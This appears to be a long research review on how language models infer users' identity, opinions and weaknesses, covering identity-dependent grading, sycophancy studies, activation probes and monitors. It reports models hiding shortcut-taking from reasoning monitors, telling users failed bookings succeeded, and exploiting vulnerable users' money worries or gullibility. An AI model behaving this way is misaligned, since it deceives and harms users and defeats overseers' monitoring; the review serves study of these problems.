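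Shifts of this size are probably not typical of everyday use. The researchers chose tasks and models that had shown an effect in a small pilot study and dropped several tasks that had not. The dropped tasks mostly asked fairly objective questions that Claude nearly always got right, such as whether a model in a transcript had cheated. The audit also recorded what Claude said about itself and how it graded or replied to fixed prompts, which may differ from how it performs in real work.

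The grading result still matters in practice because researchers often use models to grade other models. Two people could submit the same answers and get slightly different scores. For most answers, the scores shifted together, but for 28 of the 100 graded exchanges, the ranking differed between famous AI people and ordinary users. Telling Claude to be objective only narrowed the gap. Some detailed marking schemes closed it, but the longest of the four model-written schemes did not.

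### The same test on 24 models

Zhong and colleagues repeated the dilemmas and grading with 24 models from six families to test whether the effect was specific to Claude. They compared Askell with two invented people at Anthropic and two with ordinary Gmail addresses, using a plain system prompt instead of Claude Code.

Stated confidence was lower for Askell than for the Gmail users in 22 of the 24 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 after correction for the number of tests. Grades were lower for Askell in 21 models (significantly in 13) when the researchers presented the exchange one way, and in 22 (significantly in 12) when they presented it the other way. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Newer models did not consistently show larger or smaller shifts.

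Testing a model with only one person's identity can understate how differently it treats others. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places, but the largest shifts were for Yudkowsky, and Askell ranked 45th. "Angel Diaz", an invented name with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranked second, compared with 37th on Claude. Diaz has no reputation, so the affiliation alone may be enough to cause a shift in some models.

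### When the reasoning does not mention the user

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for problems. Zhong and colleagues used a judge model to find reasoning that mentioned who the user was. In the main Claude tests, they checked the identities with the most extreme shifts and found such mentions in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%).

In the comparison built around Askell, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although several still changed their answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. The low rates may be partly due to some companies providing only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out a passing remark. But the rate also fell in newer GLM and DeepSeek models.

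When the researchers switched off Claude's reasoning, the drop in confidence for famous AI people was still 80% to 83% as large as before. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on written reasoning, and Claude may have had little to write down. A model that doesn't mention the user in its reasoning isn't necessarily hiding anything.

The results differed when the researchers stated a user's expertise, describing invented employees of AI companies as people who test deployed Claude models for misaligned behaviour. Claude's confidence fell by 3.82 points with reasoning and by 1.70 without it. For some of these users, Claude raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 48% of responses and referred to the user's identity in 25%. Someone monitoring the reasoning would have a fair chance of noticing this effect, but would probably miss the effect of a recognised name. A decoder might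 find that recognition in the activations, which Zhong and colleagues did not examine.

It isn't known why newer models mention the user less. Training may have discouraged such remarks without stopping the behaviour. In October 2026, Google reported a similar case involving shortcuts rather than inferences about users. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

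In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The experiment was small and contributed to no released model, and Zhong and colleagues have no evidence that similar pressure caused the decline they measured. But it shows that a model can stop mentioning a behaviour while continuing it. If a developer penalised every mention of the user's identity, the absence of such mentions would be poor evidence that the model had started treating users alike.

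### When the result depends on the cue

Most users are not famous, so audits of ordinary bias vary group identities such as gender or race, and the auditor has to decide how to signal the group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways. Four put either a typical name or an explicit statement ("I am a woman") in the system prompt or the user's message. The other two placed an earlier conversation before the request, either from a real person in the PRISM collection or written by a language model.

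The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and open models with up to 72 billion parameters, on 1,666 questions. The questions covered medical and legal advice, government benefits, politics, salaries, false medical claims, blame in personal disputes, and writing about political issues. The researchers paired each question with ten identities based on age, gender or race, and collected more than ten million replies.

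Gemma 3 27B's answer to one health question varied with the cue to the user's gender. With no information about the user, it answered yes. When the user stated a gender, it answered no for the woman, the man and the non-binary user. When the system prompt stated the gender, it answered yes only for the non-binary user. After an earlier conversation, it answered yes for all three.

Each cue had 24 tests for a difference between groups, one for each combination of eight tasks and three attributes. An explicit statement in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of them, a real conversation in 9, and a name in the system prompt in 1. Two researchers could therefore audit the same models on the same questions and reach opposite conclusions about bias, depending on which cue they used. The cue could also change the direction of the difference. When judging disputes, models often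 scored lower for white users and higher for Black users if the cue was a conversation, and the reverse if it was an explicit statement.

Scores under different cues still correlated strongly, at 0.91 to 0.96. Much of this correlation probably comes from the questions, since a question that nearly always gets a yes will get one under any cue. The correlation can therefore be high even if the group that fares worse changes from one cue to another.

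Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicit statement as a signal that the user wants a tailored answer. This is plausible because people rarely mention their race before asking about a salary unless they think it matters. The researchers consider real conversations the most realistic cue and warn that explicit statements may exaggerate how much models personalise.

The results for real conversations are less certain than they look. Each group had only five conversations, and the researchers did not control their topics, so the 9 differences may partly reflect what the conversations were about. The significance test also compared individual replies, so one unusual conversation could affect hundreds of replies and appear as a difference between groups. Using more conversations and matching their topics across groups would help.

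The researchers also found that adding any identity lowered accuracy on the personal disputes by up to seven points. An auditor who compared Black users only with users with no stated identity might blame race for a drop that occurs with any stated identity. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing famous users with ordinary users who also had a name, an address and a background.

### Who gets worse answers

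A model that recommends different films to two people may serve both equally well. Quality is easier to measure on questions with known answers, and two of Weeber and colleagues' tasks, on medical claims and on disputes, had reference answers. Under some cues, the models were over five points less accurate on both tasks for non-binary users than for men. The medical result is more worrying because fact-checkers had established which claims were true, while the correct answer for the disputes was just the majority view on Reddit.

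The models' advice also differed between groups, but these differences are harder to judge. Models told older users to seek medical attention over ten percentage points more often, and suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher for them, but only when the prompt stated the user's age. Doctors had checked that the right medical answers did not depend on who was asking, but Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that some symptoms might deserve different advice. Extreme tiredness with nausea, for example, can be a sign of a heart attack in women.

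Dialect is an especially important cue because it is present in every message and hard for users to leave out. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared models' responses to dialect and to other signs of the same group, and found that responses to dialect diverged the most. The paper suggests that models respond to particular signals, such as dialect forms or names, rather than to race or gender as such. If so, someone who writes in a dialect could get different answers than someone who only states that they belong to the group, and an audit based on names would miss this.

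*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* reports a case in which seeming educated put users at a disadvantage, although one might expect less educated users to get worse answers. A reader defended the behaviour, arguing that a coding assistant should defer to a skilled programmer and stand up to a beginner. That would be sensible if the apparent skill were relevant to the question, but a good vocabulary is weak evidence that someone is right about a particular fact.

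The evidence on nationality is mostly indirect. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites earlier findings that models tie names to cultural stereotypes, with pronounced biases for Korean, Indian and Russian culture. Zhong and colleagues cite a study in which Claude expressed different values depending on the language of the conversation, emphasising rigour more in English than in Hindi. This could disadvantage many Indian users, but it may come from differences in the training text for each language rather than from any inference about the user.

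Answers can also differ in usefulness when all of them are polite and fluent. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models recommended neighbourhoods and colleges to users who had not stated their race. The recommendations matched where people of the user's race actually live and study less closely for Black users than for white users. Each list would look reasonable on its own, so a user would have no way to notice the difference.

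### Deciding what to vary and how often

Audits are good at detecting a consistent difference in something the auditor has chosen to measure, even when the developer reveals nothing about the model's internals. They can easily miss a difference that affects only a few people. The average shift in confidence for famous AI people was less than a third of Askell's, and an audit that compared only group averages would have missed hers.

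Finding individual differences takes many requests. With 100 borderline requests, random variation in one user's suspicion rate was about 2.8 points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so reducing it to 1 point would take

100 × (2.77 / 1)² ≈ 770 requests

for each user. An auditor who tests hundreds of users also has to expect some extreme results by chance, and should repeat the test on the most extreme ones with new requests.

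The choice of cue affects the results for individuals as well as for groups. Claude showed 11 points less suspicion towards Askell when it had her published email address, but only 3.3 points less when it had one the researchers constructed from her name and employer. The published address may have appeared in Claude's training data. An audit that varies only names and addresses can't detect whether a model treats someone differently after recognising their writing style.

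An audit also cannot establish what the model inferred. Claude might have become less confident because it recognised Askell, because it expected anyone at Anthropic to check its answers, or because it suspected a test. The invented colleagues help to separate the first explanation from the other two, but the model may also be more likely to suspect a test when the user is a famous safety researcher. With an open model such as GLM-5.2, researchers could look in the activations for both recognition of the user and suspicion of a test, and remove them one at a time. If removing the suspicion restored the model's confidence while it still recognised the user, the loss of confidence would have had little to do with who the user was.

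When an audit finds no difference in treatment, the model may still hold information about the user, as Gemma did about the mortgage applicants. That information could affect its answer to a different request.

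## How inferred opinions lead to sycophancy

An audit can show that a model answers two people differently, but not what it inferred about them. Those inferences matter for sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy about opinions takes two steps. The model estimates what the user believes, and its policy then determines whether it agrees. A sycophantic model may estimate the user's beliefs well, and improving the estimate can even make its answers worse.

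### How a better estimate can produce worse answers

Suppose a user asks whether a certain supplement prevents colds. The model is 90% sure that it doesn't, and gives a probability *b* that the user believes it does. Training has taught the model to value a reply at 1 if it matches the user's view, plus *w* if it is accurate. Endorsing the claim is then worth *b* + 0.1*w* on average, and correcting it is worth (1 − *b*) + 0.9*w*. Correcting the user pays only if

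*w* > (2*b* − 1) / 0.8

| Probability that the user believes the claim | Value of accuracy needed for a correction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 0 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.75 |
| 1.0 | more than 1.25 |

A model with no information about the user's opinion will correct a false claim if accuracy has any value, but a model that is certain the user believes the claim will correct it only if accuracy is worth at least a quarter more than approval.

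Now let *w* be 1, and suppose that half of all users believe the claim. A model that can't tell which users believe it tells everyone that the supplement doesn't work. If its confidence is justified, it is accurate 90% of the time and receives an average reward of 1.4 per reply. A model that correctly infers each user's view tells the believers that the supplement works. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but its average reward rises to 1.5. Training on this reward would therefore favour the second model, even though it misinforms half of its users.

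Real models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it shows two ways to intervene. One is to raise *w* above 1.25, so that the model corrects the user no matter how confident it is about their opinion. The other is to lower *b* by hiding the user's opinion, but this works only until the user reveals it.

### What raters reward

For a model trained on human ratings, the raters' preferences help set *w*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument or poem more if the user claimed to like it. When the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even when the user added that they were really not sure.

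To look for a cause of sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, then used those features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6%, and the raters also favored truthful replies.

Newer evidence suggests that this pressure varies greatly between groups of raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted agreement with a user's claim from unwarranted agreement. It reports how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, 8.6 in votes from a public website for comparing models, and 1.5 in a dataset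 designed to represent people from five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For false claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points on the public website and −2.3 in the five-country dataset.

Automated judges can also push models toward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. After 1,000 training steps, small Llama models rewarded for 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite values. The experiment shows how this could happen, but it doesn't measure how often it does, because the researchers had picked the values most likely to show an effect.

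### Adding a user's history

If a better estimate of the user's opinion increases sycophancy, then giving a model more information about the user should too. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave several models these conversations, or memory profiles summarising them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

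| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Much of this increase may have little to do with knowing the user. Conversations without personal details raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of their larger effect. In the two models tested for this, advice was not significantly more sycophantic when the model understood the participant's personality better.

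Political explanations gave a different result. Participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, on a four-point scale, and how accurately the model had guessed their politics, on a five-point scale. The conversations alone made no significant difference to the match, but each extra point of accuracy raised it by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The two-step account predicts this, although the same participants gave both ratings, and an explanation can suit someone's politics without being inaccurate.

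Bhattacharjee and colleagues had more control over what information the models received. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to a particular invented person and designed to draw agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Putting that person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, while another person's profile had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths and science conversation separated the profile from the message, the average increase fell to 3.9 points.

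The comparison with another person's profile shows that not just any profile would have had the same effect. It doesn't show that the model used the profile to estimate the user's opinion, since most of the messages already made that opinion fairly clear. A matching profile might also make a claim look better founded, for example by showing that the user has relevant experience.

The results may also depend on whether messages are tailored to each person. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same requests with many profiles. Of the requests that drew sycophantic replies, 57.8% did so for at least three quarters of the profiles, and 5.5% did so for a quarter or fewer. For most of these requests, then, the user's details made little difference.

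### Opinions the user never stated

A stronger test of the first step leaves out the user's opinion, so the model has to infer it. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about US policy. Each prompt stated the user's political group, the user's opinion, both or neither. Three judge models scored each reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

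All 13 models shifted towards the views they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that shifted most were often the least affected by stated opinions (the correlation was −0.76). Kimi K2.5's replies to right-leaning and left-leaning groups differed by 15.8 points, but it moved slightly *away* from stated opinions, so a test that used only stated opinions would have made it look resistant to sycophancy. By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 4.6 points for groups and 10.3 for stated opinions.

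The inferred opinion sometimes outweighed the stated one. When a user from the Committed Conservatives group argued for a left-leaning position, the answers from Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right, away from the view the user had argued for.

The inference was easy, however, because the descriptions were explicit about politics, as in "older Republican-aligned group". The prompt also told the model that it was writing for a user with this background, which it could have taken as a request to tailor the answer. Less obvious cues might have weaker effects.

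### How much a user's opinion should count

The supplement example treated the user's belief as irrelevant to whether the claim is true, but people's beliefs are often evidence. Suppose users are three times as likely to believe the claim if it is true. Learning that this user believes it should lower the model's confidence that it is false from 90% to 75%, because the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. If *p* is the probability that the claim is false, and is above one half, the condition for correcting the user becomes

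*w* > (2*b* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

For a user who certainly believes the claim, the required *w* rises from 1.25 to 2. Some of the extra agreement is now reasonable, so counting changed answers would overstate sycophancy.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two by comparing the user with a stranger. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a conversation would end or whether an action was moral. One version of each prompt contained no opinion, another said that a named person believed in a certain outcome, and a third said "I believe" instead. The excess attributable to the user is

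user effect = log-odds(user believes it) − log-odds(stranger believes it)

| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect of the user's | A probability of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

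The last column shows only the extra effect of an opinion being the user's rather than a stranger's. In GPT-4o mini, most of the shift would have happened whoever held the opinion. In the two smallest models, almost all of the shift came from the opinion being the user's. The comparison assumes that the user and the stranger are equally credible, which is reasonable when the prompt gives no information about either.

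A second measure in the same study checks the model against Bayes' rule. The researchers asked the model for its initial probability and how likely the evidence would be under each outcome, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the final probability. When Llama 3.2 3B had already overreacted to the evidence, shifting further towards the user's opinion increased its error by 0.21. When it had underreacted, the shift reduced its error by 0.09, so sycophancy accidentally brought it closer to the calculated probability. But the calculation gives the user's opinion no weight, so a model that gave it a fair amount of weight would also seem to be in error.

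*Resist and Update* (2026) avoids that problem by stating how reliable the user is. If a user is right 80% of the time, their testimony should multiply the odds by 4, and if they are right half the time, it should change nothing. The same disagreement can be good evidence in one version of a prompt and only pressure in another. *Pander Score* (2026) instead uses questions on which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and screens out prompts that contain new evidence. This is closer to ordinary conversation but less precise, because nobody can say exactly how much weight an ordinary user's opinion deserves.

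### Deferring to the text instead of the user

A model could also agree with its users without modelling them, by giving too much weight to whatever the text asserts. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, make this case using four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but an apparently credible source had far more influence than the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

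The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The models followed the user's claim about as often in both cases, which counts against the idea that they do so to win approval. However, in both cases the researchers also told the models that only factual correctness would affect the score. This is like raising *w* in the earlier example, so it may have weakened the desire for approval that the test was meant to detect.

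Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that even a sentence that asserts nothing has an effect. They measured how far the model's own answer led the suggested one, in log-odds, with and without the suggestion:

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A suggestion can change a model's answer only if its push toward another answer is at least as large as the original answer's lead. A push of 3 overturns a lead of 2 but not a lead of 5, so a model that rarely changes its answer may have been more confident at the start. On a test of general knowledge, across 13 versions of open models, the sentence "One of the listed options is B" produced between 50% and 100% of the push produced by a professor's endorsement. That sentence expresses no opinion, so this part of the effect can't depend on an inference about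 what the user believes.

This tendency was already present before the models were trained as assistants, but giving way in conversation seems to come later. When a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, the models without this training mostly kept their answers, while the trained assistants gave way more often. On questions they knew the answer to, the assistants followed "I think the answer is X" 12% to 52% of the time when the user said it before the question, but 61% to 100% of the time when the user said it in reply to their answer. The presence of an assertion in the text doesn't by itself explain why the same words have much more effect as an objection. But a model could learn to give way to objections without forming any lasting estimate of the user's opinion.

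The distinction affects how developers should reduce sycophancy. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it followed a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Opus 5 was less sycophantic partly because it was less likely to follow suggestions in general. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore scores giving in to pressure and learning from evidence separately, and also tests the same evidence when it is presented as the user's own claim.

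### What researchers have found in the activations

Most activation studies of sycophancy have found representations of agreement, not of the user's opinion. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that the directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right are nearly unrelated by layer 25 (cosine similarity of about 0.07). A model could distinguish these cases using information about the correct answer, so the distinction isn't evidence of a belief about the user.

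Such probes may not detect every kind of sycophancy. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on factual questions worked almost as well on matters of opinion, and vice versa, in Gemma 3 12B, but much less well in Llama 3.1 8B. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used probes to track how far a reasoning model leans towards the user's wrong answer as it writes. On one Llama-based model, probes that detected sycophancy beat a text-only classifier by 15 points, so they picked up more than wording, but they still measured the model's own leaning.

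In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding the opinion itself. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They copied activations, layer by layer, from a prompt without an opinion into one where the user had backed a wrong answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, although the model didn't select an answer until layer 17. The opinion had therefore reached the end of the prompt before the model selected its answer.

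A small set of early heads carried this information, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it ("the lightest element" instead of "hydrogen"), so the heads do more than copy a word. But the main experiments always presented the claim as the user's own, so the heads might carry any asserted answer, whoever asserted it. The model's response to "Are you sure?" relied on a largely different set of heads, some of which seemed to suppress its original answer.

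Shapira and colleagues tested whether the components involved are specific to users. In two small models with billions of weights, they set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users. The models then deferred less to users, but they were also less likely to accept corrections from experts and reference works. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so some weights may still be specific to users.

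The clearest evidence that models form beliefs about the user comes from their assumptions about what the user wants. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) asked models what they assumed about people seeking personal advice, and "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in their answers. Steering with probes for these assumptions changed how much the models affirmed the user. The assumption is often wrong, since people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person. Models can therefore also become sycophantic by misjudging what the user wants to hear.

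The link may be fairly weak in individual replies. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the questions on 300 requests for advice and found a correlation of 0.31 between the assumption and a validating reply, so the assumption accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The model's stated belief that the user was right had a similar correlation (0.28).

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A test of whether the user's opinion matters should keep the assertions the same and change only who makes them. In one prompt, the user writes, "I think it's B, but my colleague thinks it's C." In the other, the user backs C and the colleague backs B. If the model responds only to the assertions, the swap should make no difference. If it defers to the user, its answer should move from B towards C. Shapira and colleagues' conflict test had a similar design, but the other source was more credible than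 the user, so a model could side with that source and still give the user's opinion extra weight.

The same swap would improve the test of political labels. A description of a conservative might lead a model to write conservative text even if the person described is the user's neighbour. Fu and colleagues always attached the description to the user, so they can't rule this out.

A model that passes the swap test might still be responding to the word "I" without inferring what the user believes. To check this, researchers could steer the inferred opinion from "the user believes B" to "the user believes C", with the usual controls, and see whether the answer moves towards C. They should then repeat the edit on prompts where only a colleague has expressed an opinion. An equal effect would suggest that they had edited a general representation of what the text asserts.

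### What a monitor would add

Testing only a model's answers can't show whether it resists sycophancy or just hasn't inferred the user's opinion yet. In the supplement example, a model with *w* = 2 and a model with *w* = 0.5 both correct a user whose opinion they don't know. But the model with *w* = 0.5 starts to endorse the claim once *b* passes 0.7, which may happen only after someone switches on its memory. A monitor that estimated *b* would let a tester compare how often the two models agree with the user when they are equally certain of the user's opinion.

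A monitor could also detect opinions that the model infers but the user never stated. In Fu and colleagues' study, the judges marked 38% of replies as treating one position as the only defensible one when the user stated an opinion, 30% when the model had only a group label for the user, and 18% when it had neither. The slant was therefore harder to see in the replies when the model had only a label than when the user stated an opinion. A monitor that showed "the model assumes you are conservative" would give the user a reason to question the answer.

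A warning every time a model inferred a user's opinion would soon become useless, because such inferences are not faults in themselves. A better trigger would combine three signs: the monitor reports a strong belief about the user's opinion, the reply agrees with that opinion, and the model answers differently when it has no information about the user. Jain and colleagues suggest comparing answers with and without user information to detect sycophancy automatically.

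Such a monitor would miss some sycophancy. A model that changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" or repeats an option because the prompt mentioned it may not have inferred any user opinion for the monitor to detect. The monitor would also have to read opinions accurately, and accuracy is harder to check for opinions than for age or gender. Jain and colleagues had participants rate the models' guesses about their politics, but the models gave those guesses when prompted, and they may differ from the beliefs that shaped the explanations.

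## How inferred weaknesses can be used for manipulation

Manipulation is an attempt to change what a user believes, feels or wants, whereas a sycophantic model fits its answer to the user's opinion and may leave their beliefs unchanged. For manipulation, the user's weaknesses, such as anxiety, loneliness, debt or a tendency to trust confident answers, may be more useful than their opinions.

### What counts as manipulation

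In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion that gets around people's ability to reason, for example through guilt or false urgency. Rational persuasion instead gives people facts and reasons they can weigh. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) look for a hidden aim, an exploited vulnerability and tailoring to the individual, though they don't require all three.

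The POMDP framework helps to make this more precise. Leaving aside later rewards, the value of an action *a* is

value(*a*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) · Σₛ′ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *R*(*s*′)

If the state includes what the user wants, a booking system can earn its reward either by finding the flight the user wants or by persuading the user to want a flight it has. Many designers of older systems ruled out the second way, perhaps unintentionally, by assuming that a user's goal hardly ever changed, but chat models have no similar restriction.

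A system manipulates a user when it chooses what to say for its effect on the user's state, and the user would object if they knew what it was doing and why. The second condition is needed because a good teacher also chooses words for their effect on a student's beliefs. Flattery can meet both conditions if its purpose is to make someone dependent on the system.

An AI's influence on a user may change whether the user objects to it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a reward function that depends on a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change. The person may then judge the same event bad before the AI influences them and good afterwards. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each one either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. For judging manipulation,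 it seems better to rely on the user's views from before the conversation, because people can accept in advance that good evidence might change their minds.

An experiment with 488 people suggests that knowing about the influence does reduce its effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), participants sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. When the interface pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives, participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards that objective. All the participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment didn't test whether such warnings would also put people off honest advice.

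### Learning to single out susceptible users

A model can manipulate people without being instructed to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 3 8B through several rounds of conversations and training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some conversations resembled therapy, while others dealt with bookings that failed because of an error, advice about risky choices, or politics.

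At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded harmful behaviour. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible. Only a few, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

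Susceptible users can matter even if they are only 2% of all users. Suppose they give encouragement a reward of 1 and good advice 0, and everyone else does the opposite. A model that gives everyone good advice gets an average reward of 0.98, and one that gives everyone encouragement gets 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each group the response it prefers and get 1. This gain over good advice for everyone is only 0.02, but the reward includes no penalty for treating the groups differently.

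The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried had limited success:

- **Safety data:** Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.
- **Filtering:** A judge model removed harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
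- **Benchmarks:** Tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

The model's written reasoning was not much help either, since it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment relied on simulated ratings and made the inference fairly easy by describing each user's character, although the results held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 1.5 million real Claude conversations and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Real users' ratings can therefore reward harmful replies, as Williams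 and colleagues had assumed. This isn't evidence that Claude had learned to target anyone, and it most often distorted beliefs by validating what users already thought.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a related effect when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. These results concern deception of whole audiences, so they don't show that models pick out the weakest members.

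### When an operator sets the goal

A company can get targeted manipulation without any training by giving its chat assistant a sales goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. In one, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed in the system prompt to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it.

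The researchers first recorded which option each model preferred, then made the other option the operator's goal. Each customer message contained either a weakness ("Money is extremely tight for me right now") or its opposite ("Money is not an issue for me right now"). Two judge models marked whether the reply used that sentence to push the operator's option. If *e* is the share of replies that did so, the targeting effect is

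τ = [ *e*(goal, weakness) − *e*(no goal, weakness) ] − [ *e*(goal, opposite) − *e*(no goal, opposite) ]

For example, if the goal raised the share from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 2% to 10% for the others, τ would be 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of ordinary selling, which can also use a customer's wealth as an argument.

Across the nine open models, the measured effect was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and the models exploited a lack of knowledge less than they exploited knowledge. Of all 15 models, 12 used distress or money worries to promote the goal. The newest Gemini model tested had effects of about 20 points for both. This behaviour is avoidable, since GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the goal.

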